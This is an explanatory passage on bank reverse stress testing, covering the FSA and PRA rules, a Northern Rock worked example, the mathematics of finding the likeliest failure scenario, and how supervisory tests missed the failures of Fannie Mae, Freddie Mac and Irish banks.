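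The definition also affects the remedy, because more capital does not necessarily help a bank whose lenders are withdrawing their money. The FSA said it would not use the results to set capital requirements directly. It wanted firms to last long enough for an orderly outcome. Finance Train's *FSA Proposed Changes to Reverse Stress Testing*, a summary of the 2008 proposal, lists the possibilities: the market might decide it had been wrong, the firm might shrink or find a buyer, or the authorities might wind it down. The FSA said it was not trying to prevent every failure.

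A loss of confidence is harder to define than a ratio, however, because no published figure marks the point at which lenders lose faith in a firm. Each firm therefore had to decide what would count as failure, which left some room to choose a definition that gave a comfortable answer. The FSA could partly check this by asking a firm to state the level of financial resources at which it expected to fail.

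### From the failure back to its causes

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) held two rounds of meetings with firms in 2010 and published its answers to 45 of their questions in *Reverse stress-testing surgeries* (2011). The answers describe the procedure more fully than the rule does.

A bank first has to describe its failure, and the FSA suggested three starting points. One is a cause, such as market participants noticing that the bank is over-exposed to a risky sector. Another is a consequence, such as other firms refusing to deal with the bank except on ruinous terms. The third is the final impact, when the bank can do no new business and its income stops. In a real failure these occur in that order, but the bank can start from any of them and work out the other two.

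The bank then collects events that could lead there, alone or in combination. The rule required firms to go through every type of risk in their capital assessments and to consider the collapse of a major counterparty, or the market disruption that such a collapse might cause. The events could occur at any time in the next three to five years. They could be sudden, like the discovery of a large internal fraud, or slow. The FSA accepted slow scenarios in which a firm takes too little risk and loses its business to rivals that take more.

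A scenario qualifies for a reverse stress test only if the business still fails after the bank has taken every management action currently open to it. If selling assets or cutting dividends would save the bank, it has to make the scenario worse or find another. The bank therefore has to write down how it expects to save itself and what would make each step fall short. Much of what went wrong in 2008 involved steps like these, such as when banks could not find buyers for assets or investors for new shares, so this part of the exercise seems most likely to reveal a hidden assumption.

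In practice, much of a reverse stress test runs forwards. Staff propose a scenario, work out its effects, see whether the bank survives and adjust the scenario. Large banks can also search for scenarios statistically, but the FSA's answers describe starting with a wide set and narrowing it to the few that threaten the bank most. The UK Actuarial Profession's *Response to CP08/24*, its reply to the 2008 consultation, called the term "reverse stress test" "somewhat misleading", though for other reasons.

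The bank must also judge how likely each scenario is, but it can rank them instead of assigning probabilities. The FSA wanted banks to identify the most likely scenarios given that the business fails, whether or not their absolute probability was high. A board therefore can't dismiss a market freeze just by saying it is unlikely, as it could if asked the usual question of whether a freeze is likely. It has to name the most likely way the bank could fail, so it can rule out a freeze only by naming something more likely.

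But the FSA weakened this in the same document by requiring scenarios to be plausible and by not making firms record those they had dismissed as too unlikely. A bank like Northern Rock could therefore still have dismissed a market freeze as implausible early in the process, leaving no record for a supervisor to find.

If the test shows that the risk of failure is higher than the bank's own standards allow, the bank has to act. It can strengthen the defences that fell short, prepare new ones or change its business plan. Any measure it chooses has to be possible in the time the scenario allows, so a bank preparing for a three-week crisis can't rely on negotiating a credit line that would take three months to arrange.

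Finally, the board or senior management must review and approve the test at least once a year. The FSA recommended that the board do this, and expected it to suggest events and challenge the results as well as sign them off. Supervisors would normally send a poor test back with comments. They might also compare tests across firms. If several banks reported that the failure of the same outside contractor could make them fail, the FSA would learn of a common weakness that none of those banks could see alone.

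### Small firms and subsidiaries

Every scenario starts as a written account of what happens and why. The FSA let small firms largely stop there but expected large and complex ones to add figures from the outset. This was sensible because a small building society may have no proper model of its funding but can still explain who lends to it and what would make them stop.

A group had to test itself as a whole, and each regulated firm inside it had to run its own test. If a subsidiary was too small to matter to the group and depended on the group for survival, it needed only a short statement referring to the group's test. For a British subsidiary that relied wholly on a foreign parent, the parent's collapse was an obvious first scenario. The FSA also wanted the subsidiary to look for local causes, since a failure in its own operations could bring it down while the parent stayed healthy.

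### Northern Rock, worked backwards

At the end of 2006, Northern Rock got about 40% of its funding by packaging its mortgages into securities and selling them. Another 24% came from wholesale borrowing and 6% from covered bonds, which a bank issues with mortgages set aside as security. In total, about 70% of its funding came from professional investors. Suppose its board had carried out a reverse stress test that winter.

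The reverse stress test would begin with the bank's failure. Under the FSA's definition, the natural choice is that nobody will lend to the bank. If the bank really could survive the 40% fall in house prices in the test that Applegarth described to Members of Parliament, that fall alone would not cause it to fail, and the board would have to look for other causes.

All of Northern Rock's lenders might stop lending after a scandal or a large loss at the bank. They might also stop for reasons unconnected with it, because they had lost money on other mortgages or needed their cash at home. Investors would then buy no new mortgage securities, leaving the bank with loans it had meant to sell. It would need to borrow more to fund those loans just as other lenders were pulling back. In 2009 the Basel Committee wrote a principle telling banks to include loans awaiting sale in their stress tests,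 however likely the sale seems.

A simple calculation of how long the bank's cash would last gives the board something specific to debate. In this invented example, the bank has £6 billion of liquid assets, and £3 billion of its borrowing falls due each month. It pays out £2 billion a month in new mortgages, which it plans to sell, and existing borrowers repay £1 billion a month. If the markets shut completely, the bank loses 3 + 2 − 1 = £4 billion a month and runs out of cash in six weeks. If it also stops lending at once, it loses £2 billion a month and lasts three months.

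To last six months, the bank can lose only £1 billion a month. Its lenders must therefore renew every loan that falls due if the bank keeps lending, or a third of them if it stops. The calculation doesn't include house prices, so a fall in them of any size would not have tested this part of the business unless the scenario also specified what the lenders would do.

The next event in the scenario is the rescue. A bank running short of cash can ask the central bank for an emergency loan. Such a loan set off the run at Northern Rock, though a board might reasonably count it as a defence. The National Audit Office (2009), which audits British public spending, reports that customers queued once they learned of the support and withdrew just over £4.6 billion in a few days. The Treasury announced a guarantee for the deposits on 17 September 2007, later extended it to some of the wholesale funding,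 and nationalised the bank in February 2008.

This exercise reveals the assumption that somebody would always buy Northern Rock's mortgages or lend against them. It also reveals a narrower assumption that the bank could replace one source of money with another. All three sources depended on investors' willingness to hold claims on British mortgages, so they could all close together if investors lost that willingness. A further assumption concerned how long a closure might last. Applegarth told the committee that the bank had not tested a "rapid and long-lasting" closure of the markets, according to News Sniffer's *Rock risks 'were not foreseeable'*, a saved copy of a news report. In the invented example, the bank could survive a month-long closure even if it kept lending.

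The board could then have borrowed for longer terms, held more liquid assets, attracted more deposits or grown more slowly. Each would have reduced profits in 2006 to protect against something that had not happened yet. Standby credit from other banks would have been cheaper, but it depends on the same assumption, because those banks are also short of cash in a general freeze.

Northern Rock is the example here because it failed in this way, so the reasoning above goes straight to the right answer. A board in 2006 would have had a long list of possible causes of failure, with a freeze perhaps fourth, and no way of knowing which one was coming. *FSA under fire over Northern Rock* reports that the FSA's own stress tests had left out a general crisis in the credit markets. If someone at the bank had already considered a freeze and rejected it, as Applegarth's evidence to Parliament suggests,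 a reverse stress test would not have revealed a new risk. At best, it would have made the freeze harder to dismiss by requiring the board to say which failure it considered more likely.

### The rules now in force

When the FSA was replaced in 2013, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, took over supervising British banks and kept the test. The PRA Rulebook's *Reverse Stress Testing* (2015) still requires a bank to test its business plan to failure, judge how likely the causes are, act where the risk is too high and have the result approved each year. The PRA's commentary on the rule, *The Internal Capital Adequacy Assessment Process (ICAAP)* (2015), repeats the FSA's definition of failure almost word for word, as does the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

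The FSA said that a firm "should" consider the failure of a major counterparty or the market disruption that might follow, while the PRA says that it "could". The softer wording is a loss, because this is the kind of event that closed the funding markets in 2008. But the PRA also says it will, if necessary, require a bank to deal with a risk of failure that the test has revealed. It invites banks to use their reverse stress tests as the starting point for recovery plans, which set out how a bank would restore itself after a severe shock.

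Since 20 January 2026, British banks that qualify as "small domestic deposit takers" have had to run a reverse stress test only every two years, under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *The Strong and Simple Framework* (2026). They may also keep it mostly qualitative. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *The ICAAP and the SREP for SDDTs*, such a test could identify what might make the bank fail, assess the remedies, and look for ways to prevent those problems or limit their effects. A bank that submits a poor test may have to produce another within a year.

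The international guidance has softened too. In 2009 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision said that a stress testing programme "should" determine which scenarios could threaten a bank's survival. Its January 2026 version says only that reverse stress tests "can be useful" for identifying a bank's core vulnerabilities. That version defines failure by breached ratios, insolvency or illiquidity, without mentioning lost confidence. It is also guidance, which the Committee leaves out when it reviews whether countries have adopted its standards.

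The European Banking Authority, which writes common guidance for supervisors in the EU, told banks in its 2018 guidelines on stress testing to make reverse tests a regular part of their programmes. Under these guidelines, as under the British rule, a test can start from an unviable business model. In May 2012, American agencies issued joint guidance for banks with more than $10 billion of assets, in which they described reverse stress testing as one of several approaches a bank might use. The Federal Reserve's annual test is still a forward one.

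Failure is easier to define for a clearing house than for a bank. A clearing house collects money from its members in advance to cover the losses if some of them default, and it is in danger when the losses exceed that money. Under international principles issued in April 2012, clearing houses should look for the extreme market conditions in which this would happen. A bank has to guess when its lenders will lose confidence, but a clearing house can calculate much of the answer from its members' positions.

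## How can the likeliest route to failure be calculated?

A bank can calculate much of its reverse stress test, as a clearing house does, if it defines failure as a number, such as a loss of a given size or a capital ratio of 4.5%. It then needs a formula that turns events into losses, and an estimate of how likely those events are, alone and together. Finding the most likely way to fail then becomes an optimisation problem. A computer can solve most versions of it, and a person can solve the simplest by hand.

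Calculating the likeliest route to failure is attractive because nobody has to think of the scenario first. A board that dislikes the result has to dispute one of the inputs, and most of the difficulty lies in those inputs.

### The likeliest scenario that loses enough

Glasserman, Kang and Kang (2013), in *Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood*, state the problem as finding the most likely scenario among all those in which the loss is at least ℓ. "Most likely" means having the highest probability density, because any exact combination of numbers has a probability of practically zero.

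Write a scenario as z, a list with one number for each risk factor. The solution needs three more ingredients:

- m is the list of the factors' average values.
- S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much the factors vary and how they move together. Its diagonal holds each factor's variance (the standard deviation squared). The entry for a pair of factors is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations.
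- c is the list of the bank's sensitivities, meaning what it loses for each unit that a factor moves. The total loss is c′z, which is shorthand for multiplying each factor by its sensitivity and adding up the results.

If the factors follow a joint normal distribution, the density of a scenario falls as this quantity rises:

q = (z − m)′ S⁻¹ (z − m),

where S⁻¹ is the inverse of S. The task is therefore to make q as small as possible while keeping c′z at ℓ or above. If the average loss is below ℓ, the answer must lose exactly ℓ, because a scenario that overshoots could move slightly closer to the average and still lose enough. At the minimum, no small step that keeps the loss at ℓ can reduce q any further. This is true only when S⁻¹(z − m) is a multiple of c, so z − m = k × Sc for some number k. Putting that into c′z = ℓ gives k = (ℓ − c′m)/(c′Sc), and the likeliest scenario is

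z* = m + [(ℓ − c′m) / (c′Sc)] × Sc.

Each entry of Sc is the covariance of one factor with the bank's loss, and c′Sc is the variance of the loss. How far each factor moves in the most likely failure therefore depends on its covariance with the loss, which can differ from how much harm the factor does by itself.

The same paper illustrates the difference with a currency portfolio that holds half its money in pounds and splits the rest equally between Australian dollars, euros, yen and Swiss francs, all valued in US dollars. Glasserman and colleagues estimated the likeliest scenario for a loss as bad as those in the worst 5% of months. In that scenario, the pound falls by 4.4% and the euro by 4.1%, but the holder gains on the yen, which rises by 1.0%, because the yen had tended to rise in the months when the pound fell most. Someone writing the scenario by hand would probably have made every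 currency fall, a more dramatic scenario but a less likely one.

Substituting z* back into q gives a measure of how far away failure is:

√q = (ℓ − c′m) / √(c′Sc).

This is the number of standard deviations by which a loss of ℓ exceeds the average loss.

### A mortgage lender with two risks

Suppose a mortgage lender faces only two risk factors, falls in house prices and rises in interest rates, and both average zero. House price falls have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and interest rate rises have a standard deviation of 1 point. The lender loses 0.4 for each point that house prices fall and 3 for each point that rates rise, and it fails if it loses 15 in total.

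Suppose also that the correlation is −0.5, so that rates tend to come down when house prices do, as they would if the central bank cut them in recessions. The variances are 100 and 1, and the covariance is −0.5 × 10 × 1 = −5. The entries of Sc are

The result is 100 × 0.4 − 5 × 3 = 25 for house prices and −5 × 0.4 + 1 × 3 = 1 for interest rates.

The variance of the loss is 0.4 × 25 + 3 × 1 = 13. The most likely failure is therefore 15/13 × (25, 1), a 28.8-point fall in house prices with a 1.15-point rise in rates. It lies 15/√13 = 4.2 standard deviations away, and under a normal distribution a loss at least that large has a probability of about 1 in 60,000.

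The same arithmetic with other correlations gives very different odds.

| Correlation | Fall in house prices | Rise in rates | Distance to failure | Chance of losing 15 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 28.8 points | 1.15 points | 4.2 standard deviations | about 1 in 60,000 |
| 0 | 24.0 points | 1.80 points | 3.0 standard deviations | about 1 in 740 |
| +0.5 | 22.3 points | 2.03 points | 2.5 standard deviations | about 1 in 150 |

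The loans, the sensitivities and the size of each risk are the same in every row, and only the correlation differs. Moving from the top row to the bottom one makes failure about 400 times as likely. Supervisors disagree about the correlation's sign, with the recent American scenarios fitting the top row and the Bank of England's 2025 scenario fitting the bottom one.

### Fixing the plausibility and searching for the worst loss

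A bank can also reverse the search by setting a limit on how unlikely a scenario can be, then looking for the largest loss within that limit. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) sets out this version and measures plausibility by the Mahalanobis distance, which is √q from the formula above.

For a single factor, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. For several, it also accounts for correlation. If the lender's two risks have a correlation of +0.5, a 20-point fall in house prices with a 2-point rise in rates is 2.3 standard deviations away. The same fall with a 2-point cut in rates is 4.0 away, because that combination goes against the usual pattern. When losses are a simple weighted sum, as they are for this lender, both searches lead to the same scenario. The worst loss within 2.5 standard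 deviations is 15.

Losses on real loans don't add up so simply, and Breuer and colleagues show how much a bank can miss by hand-picking a scenario. They modelled 100 loans of €10,000 each, made in Swiss francs to borrowers with a 2% chance of default. The bank expects a profit of €16,001. If GDP shrinks by 3%, which in their model is 5.42 standard deviations from the average, the expected profit barely falls, to €15,950. But in the worst scenario at the same distance from the average, the bank loses €98,101, which is more than the €80,000 of capital the rules required against these loans.

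The danger was the exchange rate, because when the franc rises, the borrowers' debts grow in euros and more borrowers default. Breuer and colleagues also ran both tests on the same kind of borrowers with loans in euros. For these loans, the recession cut the expected profit from €16,000 to €14,249, and the worst equally plausible scenario cut it to €13,291. A 3% recession was therefore a reasonable test of the euro loans but nearly useless for the franc loans, although a supervisor could easily have applied it to both.

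For safer borrowers with franc loans, the worst case depended on how far the search went. Within four standard deviations, the worst case was a weaker franc, which reduced the euro value of the bank's interest margin but left an expected profit of €13,859. Within six, it was a much stronger franc and a loss of €135,203. A bank that stopped at four would have insured itself against the wrong movement. The mathematics does not determine how far to search, which is an argument for fixing the loss instead. A reverse stress test that defined failure as losing all €80,000 would have had to extend the search to the strong franc.

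Testing one factor at a time would not have been enough either. For the riskier borrowers' franc loans at four standard deviations, the separate effects of the exchange rate, interest rates and GDP explain only about 66% of the worst loss, and the rest arises only when these factors move together.

### What fat tails change

The 25-standard-deviation days of August 2007 are reason enough to distrust probabilities taken from a normal distribution. A common replacement is Student's t distribution, which looks similar in the middle but produces extreme values more often. A parameter called the degrees of freedom controls how often, with lower numbers giving fatter tails. Glasserman and colleagues report that five to seven degrees of freedom often fit market data well.

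Fat tails change the odds of failure but not necessarily the likeliest scenario. Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull (2026) prove this for the t distribution in *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*. The density still falls as q rises, so the scenario with the smallest q remains the likeliest. For the mortgage lender, a t distribution with six degrees of freedom and the same covariances raises odds of 1 in 60,000 to about 1 in 900, and odds of 1 in 150 to about 1 in 85, without changing either scenario.

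The scenario is also unaffected by one of the errors that seriously undermined value at risk. If a calm decade makes every standard deviation look a quarter of its true size, Sc and c′Sc shrink by the same factor and z* doesn't change. The lender with a correlation of +0.5 would believe that failure was 9.9 standard deviations away instead of 2.5, but it would still find the right combination of falling house prices and rising rates. This result gives some mathematical support to the FSA's decision to let firms rank their scenarios without putting probabilities on them.

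The result holds only if the errors are proportional. If data from calm years understate one risk more than another, or give the wrong correlation, the scenario changes as well.

Market data are also often lopsided in ways that neither distribution captures, so Glasserman and colleagues offer a method that assumes less. The bank collects the past periods in which its present portfolio would have lost at least ℓ and averages the movements of each factor. With fat tails this average is too extreme, because a few enormous losses pull it outwards. Multiplying by (ν − 1)/ν, where ν is the degrees of freedom, corrects for this when losses are large. For ν between five and seven, the multiplier is between 0.80 and 0.86. Because a bank may have only a handful of large losses to average, they also calculate a region around the answer to show how uncertain it is.

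### More than one way to fail

Even with perfect data, the single likeliest scenario can give a false impression of precision. For the lender with a correlation of +0.5, that scenario combines a 22.3-point fall in house prices with a 2.03-point rise in rates. But the lender also fails if prices fall 16.3 points and rates rise 2.83 points, or if prices fall 28.3 points and rates rise 1.22 points. Each of these alternatives has 37% of the likeliest scenario's probability density, so a board that prepared only for the likeliest one would overlook other plausible routes to failure.

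Hurlin and colleagues build these rivals into their method. They wrote it with an ECB exercise in mind. In December 2025 the ECB announced that it would ask 110 banks which geopolitical events could cut their capital ratios by at least 300 basis points. The scenarios combine ordinary economic variables with an index of geopolitical risk, and the researchers suggest using one that counts newspaper articles about wars, threats and terrorism. A series of formulas converts each scenario into default rates, then into losses and risk-weighted assets, and finally into a capital ratio. Among the scenarios that push the ratio below a threshold, a computer searches for the one with the smallest Mahalanobis distance.

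The search starts from many different points, since it might otherwise settle on the nearest failure and miss a likelier one elsewhere. It then collects all the failures that are almost as likely as the likeliest one found. From these it selects a short list, typically of five to twelve, by repeatedly adding the scenario furthest from those already chosen, so that the board receives a varied set.

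The method accepts only scenarios in which geopolitical risk gets worse. That suits the ECB's question, but the most likely geopolitical route to failure may not be the most likely route overall. The threshold for failure is also much milder than the ECB's. Hurlin and colleagues set it at 97% of the starting ratio, so a bank at 12% would "fail" at 11.64%, after a fall of 36 basis points.

They also score each scenario by the chance of a joint movement at least as far from the average in any direction, and suggest using the score to compare different models. But the score depends on how many risk factors a model includes, a problem that Breuer and colleagues had tried to remove. In their illustration, two risk managers test the same bonds, one with 150 risk factors and the other with 310. If each searches a region that contains 95% of the probability, the second finds a maximum loss 1.4 times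 as large, because the region has to grow as factors are added. On Hurlin's score, the mortgage lender's failure at 4.2 standard deviations has a chance of about 1 in 5,700 with two factors, but about 1 in 7 if ten factors unrelated to the bank are added. The distance doesn't change, so it is the safer figure to report.

The formulas are ready to use, but Hurlin and colleagues have not yet applied them to a real bank's loans.

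A portfolio can sometimes fail in very different ways. In *Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas*, Zhou and Nolde (2024) studied a bank's currency portfolios using daily data from August 2008 to June 2020. One portfolio of five currencies lost heavily on some days when the Canadian dollar's exchange rate rose sharply and on others when it fell sharply. A search for the single likeliest failure would find only one of these scenarios. Averaging all the bad days would be worse, because the opposite movements would partly cancel and leave a scenario in which little happens.

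Zhou and Nolde sorted the days into two groups according to how the currencies moved with the losses, and looked for the most likely scenario in each. For each group, they used vine copulas, which model many variables jointly by combining relationships between pairs. Vine copulas allow some pairs to crash together while others don't, whereas a single correlation matrix with normal tails treats extreme days much like ordinary ones.

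The dates in the second group fall mostly from December 2015 to February 2016 and from March to June 2020, which is a problem for anyone hoping to rely on this. A tester working in November 2015 would have had more than seven years of daily data but very little evidence in it of a second way to lose money.

### Failures that spread between banks

This section has so far considered one bank failing alone. *Reverse stress testing interbank networks* (Grigat and Caccioli, 2017) looks for the smallest outside shock that would cause a given loss across a group of banks that lend to one another.

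In their model, a bank that loses capital becomes a worse borrower, so the banks that have lent to it mark down their loans and lose capital in turn. Each bank's loss in one round is

its own outside loss + the sum, over its borrowers, of (exposure to the borrower × the borrower's loss in the previous round),

where exposures and losses are fractions of each bank's capital. (A further constant, left out here, sets how strongly a borrower's loss affects the value of its debt.)

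If all the banks are alike, one number, λ, describes how much of each round's loss passes into the next. An outside loss of u that persists grows to u × (1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^(T−1)) after T rounds. The same sum describes forced selling in the system-wide test. For every bank to lose 10% of its capital within ten rounds, it takes an outside loss of 5% of capital if λ is 0.5, 1% if λ is 1, and less than 0.1% if λ is 1.5.

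Grigat and Caccioli applied the model to 44 large European banks, using balance sheets from 2015. As they increased the amplification, the shock needed to cause a given loss became smaller and fell on fewer banks. They then added 5% to the system's total capital. When λ was above 1, dividing this capital among banks in proportion to their share of the worst-case shock reduced losses more than spreading it evenly. When λ was below 1, the two methods worked about equally well. The ranking of banks was fairly stable, with random changes of up to 10% in each bank's capital moving a bank by 0.8 places on average.

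The data give only each bank's total lending to and borrowing from other banks, so Grigat and Caccioli had to estimate who had lent to whom, and their procedure makes every bank lend to every other. In their model, banks also never react by selling assets or cutting off a borrower.

The search minimises the size of the shocks without using past probabilities, but the smallest shock is also the most likely only if shocks hit different banks independently and vary equally at each bank. In 2008 many banks held the same mortgage securities, so independence is a poor assumption for the kind of crisis being modelled.

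### How the past comes back in

Breuer and colleagues say that their search "overcomes the historic bias" because it considers every sufficiently plausible scenario, including those that have never happened. This is true of combinations of events, since the search can pair a fall in house prices with a rise in rates even if no bank has ever seen the two together. But they measure plausibility using a distribution "estimated from historical data", so past data still affect which scenarios are excluded as too implausible.

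Some versions also take the scenario from past data. Sparviero and Viola (2026), in *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios*, start from a large fall in one asset and ask what the others would most likely do. They prove that, without the assumption of a normal distribution, their estimate is the other assets' average move on past days when the first asset moved by about the chosen amount. The method converts a fall over a long period into an equal fall every day, so a 30% crash spread over 60 trading days becomes about 0.6% a day. Share markets fall by that much on many ordinary days, so the days being averaged may not be bad ones. They also allow weekly or monthly blocks instead, which would pick out rougher periods but leave fewer of them to average.

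Glasserman and colleagues acknowledge the same limit. Their method needs past losses at least as large as the one under study. When they applied it to the Federal Reserve's 2012 scenario, several of the shocks were far more extreme than anything in their quarterly data for 1990–2011, so they reduced those shocks until at least five quarters in the data were more extreme. They changed GDP growth from −4.8% to −3.6%, and the rise in the VIX, an index of how volatile investors expect share prices to be, from 28 points to 16. Even with the 2008 crisis included, the data covered too short a period for a scenario that a supervisor had already given to banks.

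They also compared the Federal Reserve's numbers with what would be expected to accompany each shock, based on past data. Given the fall in GDP or the rise in unemployment, the movements in financial markets looked extreme, partly because of the reduced shocks. This could mean that the Federal Reserve combined events that don't belong together, but departing from past patterns could equally be the point of a hypothetical scenario. The statistics can't be used to distinguish between the two, because they treat any such departure as implausible.

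Data from a calm period can also lead to confident but wrong conclusions. In the same paper, Glasserman and colleagues examined a ranking of financial firms by how far their shares fell, on average, on the worst 5% of market days between June 2006 and June 2007. The ranking identified some vulnerable firms, with Bear Stearns third and Lehman Brothers sixth, but it placed the insurer AIG only 100th, not long before AIG's losses on credit derivatives. For most of the top 50 firms, the statistical test gave more than 99% confidence that they belonged above AIG. That figure accounts for chance in which days were bad, but not for the possibility that 14 bad days in a calm year are the wrong kind of evidence, or that share prices did not reflect what AIG had insured.

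Newer work replaces the single scenario with hundreds or thousands. Aikman, Angotti and Budnik (2024), in *Enhancing Financial Stability*, simulate the euro area's economy and banks thousands of times, then use the worst 10% of outcomes after three years as their reverse stress test. This has a clear advantage over negotiation, as they report that European authorities often make the official scenario milder when refining it so that countries look more alike. The simulations also show that the main threats depend on whether a bad outcome is defined by banks' capital or their lending. Falling asset prices were a main threat to capital but mattered less for lending, which responded more to real interest rates.

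A scenario can be among the worst 10% without causing failure. In the simulations, the banks' combined capital ratio had a less than 5% chance of being 1.5 points below regulatory thresholds after three years, so more than half of the selected scenarios leave it above that level. Aikman and colleagues also require every scenario to be "consistent with historical data".

*MuSE*, an ECB working paper by Brautigam, Figueres and colleagues, describes a simulator that picks days at random from a chosen period of past stress and adds up the market movements on those days to make an artificial year. A second model calculates the effects on GDP, unemployment and house prices. Brautigam and colleagues made 300 scenarios from each of four periods: 2008, 2011, 2022, and the disruption in French government debt of 2024–25.

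The 2022 set represents geopolitical risk, because Russia invaded Ukraine that year. In the most severe scenarios, its shocks did less damage than those drawn from 2008 or 2011. But interest rates also rose steeply in 2022, which tends to help banks' profits, and Brautigam and colleagues left out the year's oil-price shocks, which were so large that they would have made the four sets hard to compare. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that banks have relatively little to fear from a repeat of 2022 without its oil shock, but not that they have little to fear from geopolitical risk in general.

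The choice of scenario may matter less than all this implies. Brautigam and colleagues found that some banks suffered large losses in all four sets, and that few were in serious trouble in only some of them. They link this to earlier work by Baes and Schaanning, who found that every stressful scenario hurts the same vulnerable banks. If that holds generally, a supervisor can identify the weakest banks without predicting the next crisis. But all four sets replay turmoil in financial markets from the same quarter-century, so agreement between them is weak evidence about a bank with an unusual weakness.

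A bank that suspects its estimates are wrong can rerun the search with correlations of its own choosing, as in the table for the mortgage lender, or ask how wrong an estimate would have to be before failure became a serious concern. For the lender with an estimated correlation of −0.5, a true value of zero would bring failure closer, from 4.2 standard deviations to 3.0. Hurlin and colleagues describe a more general method, by Pesenti and others, for finding the smallest change in the probabilities themselves that would breach a risk limit. All of these methods need past data good enough to give a starting estimate, which banks have for house prices but AI developers mostly lack for failures of their safety measures.

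A risk that has been quiet is harder to detect, even when the bank's model includes it and the correct loss from it. Suppose the lender with a correlation of +0.5 also faces a third factor, the share of its short-term borrowing that investors refuse to renew. The lender loses 0.3 for each percentage point because it has to sell assets in a hurry, and the factor is unrelated to the other two. If refusals had a standard deviation of 1 point in the calm years, the most likely failure scenario hardly changes, and investors refuse to renew only about 0.1% of the borrowing in it. If the true standard deviation is 20 points, failure is only 1.8 standard deviations away, with odds of about 1 in 25. In the most likely failure scenario, investors now refuse to renew 25% of the borrowing, while house prices fall by 11 points and rates rise by 1.

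If the bank leaves funding out of the list z, the search still returns a precise combination of house prices and interest rates, with no sign that anything is missing. The bank has to use the written procedure the FSA described to put such factors on the list before the calculation starts.

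## Have supervisory stress tests caught the failures that followed?

A stress test catches a failure if it shows a shortage of capital early enough for someone to act on it. Forward and reverse tests both depend on assumptions about how borrowers and lenders behave, and the failures of the past two decades suggest which of these assumptions tend to be wrong. The best-documented case is a test that the American government introduced before the crisis.

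### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy American mortgages from lenders or guarantee them. By mid-2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgage debt. A 1992 law required their supervisor, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to set a capital requirement using a stress test. From 2002 each company needed enough capital to survive ten years of bad housing and interest rate conditions, plus 30% for other risks. Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors concluded that a company meeting this standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Both companies reported more than enough capital in all 24 quarters that the rule was in force. In September 2008 the government took them over as insolvent, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

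Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the part of OFHEO's stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had used loans made between 1979 and 1997 to estimate how borrowers behave, and it never updated the estimates. During the crisis, four to five times as many borrowers defaulted as the model predicted, even when it was given actual house prices.

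Much of the error concerned borrowers with small deposits. In data from before 2000, someone who had borrowed more than 90% of a home's value was about four times as likely to default as someone who had borrowed less than 60%. In data from 2001 to 2008, such a borrower was 16 times as likely to default.

Frame and colleagues then ran OFHEO's ten-year scenario through three models: the original, a version re-estimated every quarter, and a re-estimated version with extra information such as credit scores, local unemployment and county house prices. For the quarter in which the companies failed, the models projected losses of 51, 170 and 370 basis points of outstanding mortgages, respectively. The legal minimum capital for guarantees was 45 basis points.

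The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO copied the scenario's house prices from those in Texas and three neighbouring states between 1984 and 1993. In the scenario, prices fell 11% from peak to trough, compared with about 18% in the real crash. They also rose slightly over the first ten quarters, when new loans are increasingly likely to default. The table gives the date at which projected losses pass 45 basis points under each combination.

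| Model | With OFHEO's house prices | With the house prices of the real crash |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Almost a year earlier |
| Re-estimated, with extra information | Near the end of 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 |

Updating the model or correcting the scenario would each have brought the warning forward by about nine months. A better model and the harsher scenario together would have given two years. But nobody in 2006 knew how far prices would fall, and Frame and colleagues don't blame OFHEO for a scenario that turned out too mild, since one severe enough to rule out any failure might cost more than it saved. Updating the model required no such foresight, only data that were already arriving. (One obstacle was that OFHEO had published every equation in the rule, which made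 changes cumbersome.)

Even the improved versions of the test covered only mortgages that the companies already had, and more than half of those that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Taken literally, the results imply that the companies could have survived the same crash with no capital had it come two years earlier, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. Policymakers had considered including future loans but decided against it because any estimate would be speculative. The American and European bank tests avoid part of this problem by assuming that banks replace loans as they mature, but if the new loans are assumed to resemble the old ones, the tests still won't capture a decline in lending standards.

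### Ireland in 2010

In July 2010 the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), which coordinated national supervisors in the EU, published stress test results for 91 banks. The pass mark was a capital ratio of 6%, using a broader measure of capital than CET1. Seven banks fell below it, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion, according to CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010). The Irish Times reported that Bank of Ireland passed with €933 million to spare and Allied Irish Banks with €352 million.

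By late November both were waiting for bailouts, as Mail & Guardian's *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank's stress test* (2010) reported, and Ireland had agreed an €85 billion rescue with the EU and the International Monetary Fund. The following March, the Central Bank of Ireland's *Capital and Liquidity Results Published for Banking Sector* (2011) required €24 billion in new capital for four banks. That brought the cost of rescuing Irish banks to about €70 billion, according to European Sources Online.

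The adverse scenario was mild for Ireland. It assumed that Irish GDP would fall by 2.1% in 2010 and grow by 1.0% in 2011, after shrinking by 7.1% in 2009. Those growth rates were 0.7 and 1.6 percentage points below the benchmark forecast, a total of 2.3 points. The total for the EU as a whole was about three points, so Ireland, one of the countries in most trouble, was tested against a smaller shock than the average.

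Under the ECB's reference figures, this produced almost no extra mortgage defaults. They put the probability that an Irish mortgage would default only 3.6% higher in 2011 than in 2009, so a default rate of 5%, for example, would have risen to 5.18%. The test also left out liquidity and assumed that no European government would default.

By July 2010, the Irish regulator had already put Allied Irish through a tougher test than the European one, though even that test greatly underestimated the bank's later problems. Allied Irish passed the European test only on the basis that it would raise the €7.4 billion the regulator had required after its own test, according to The Irish Times' *Bank of Ireland and AIB make the cut*.

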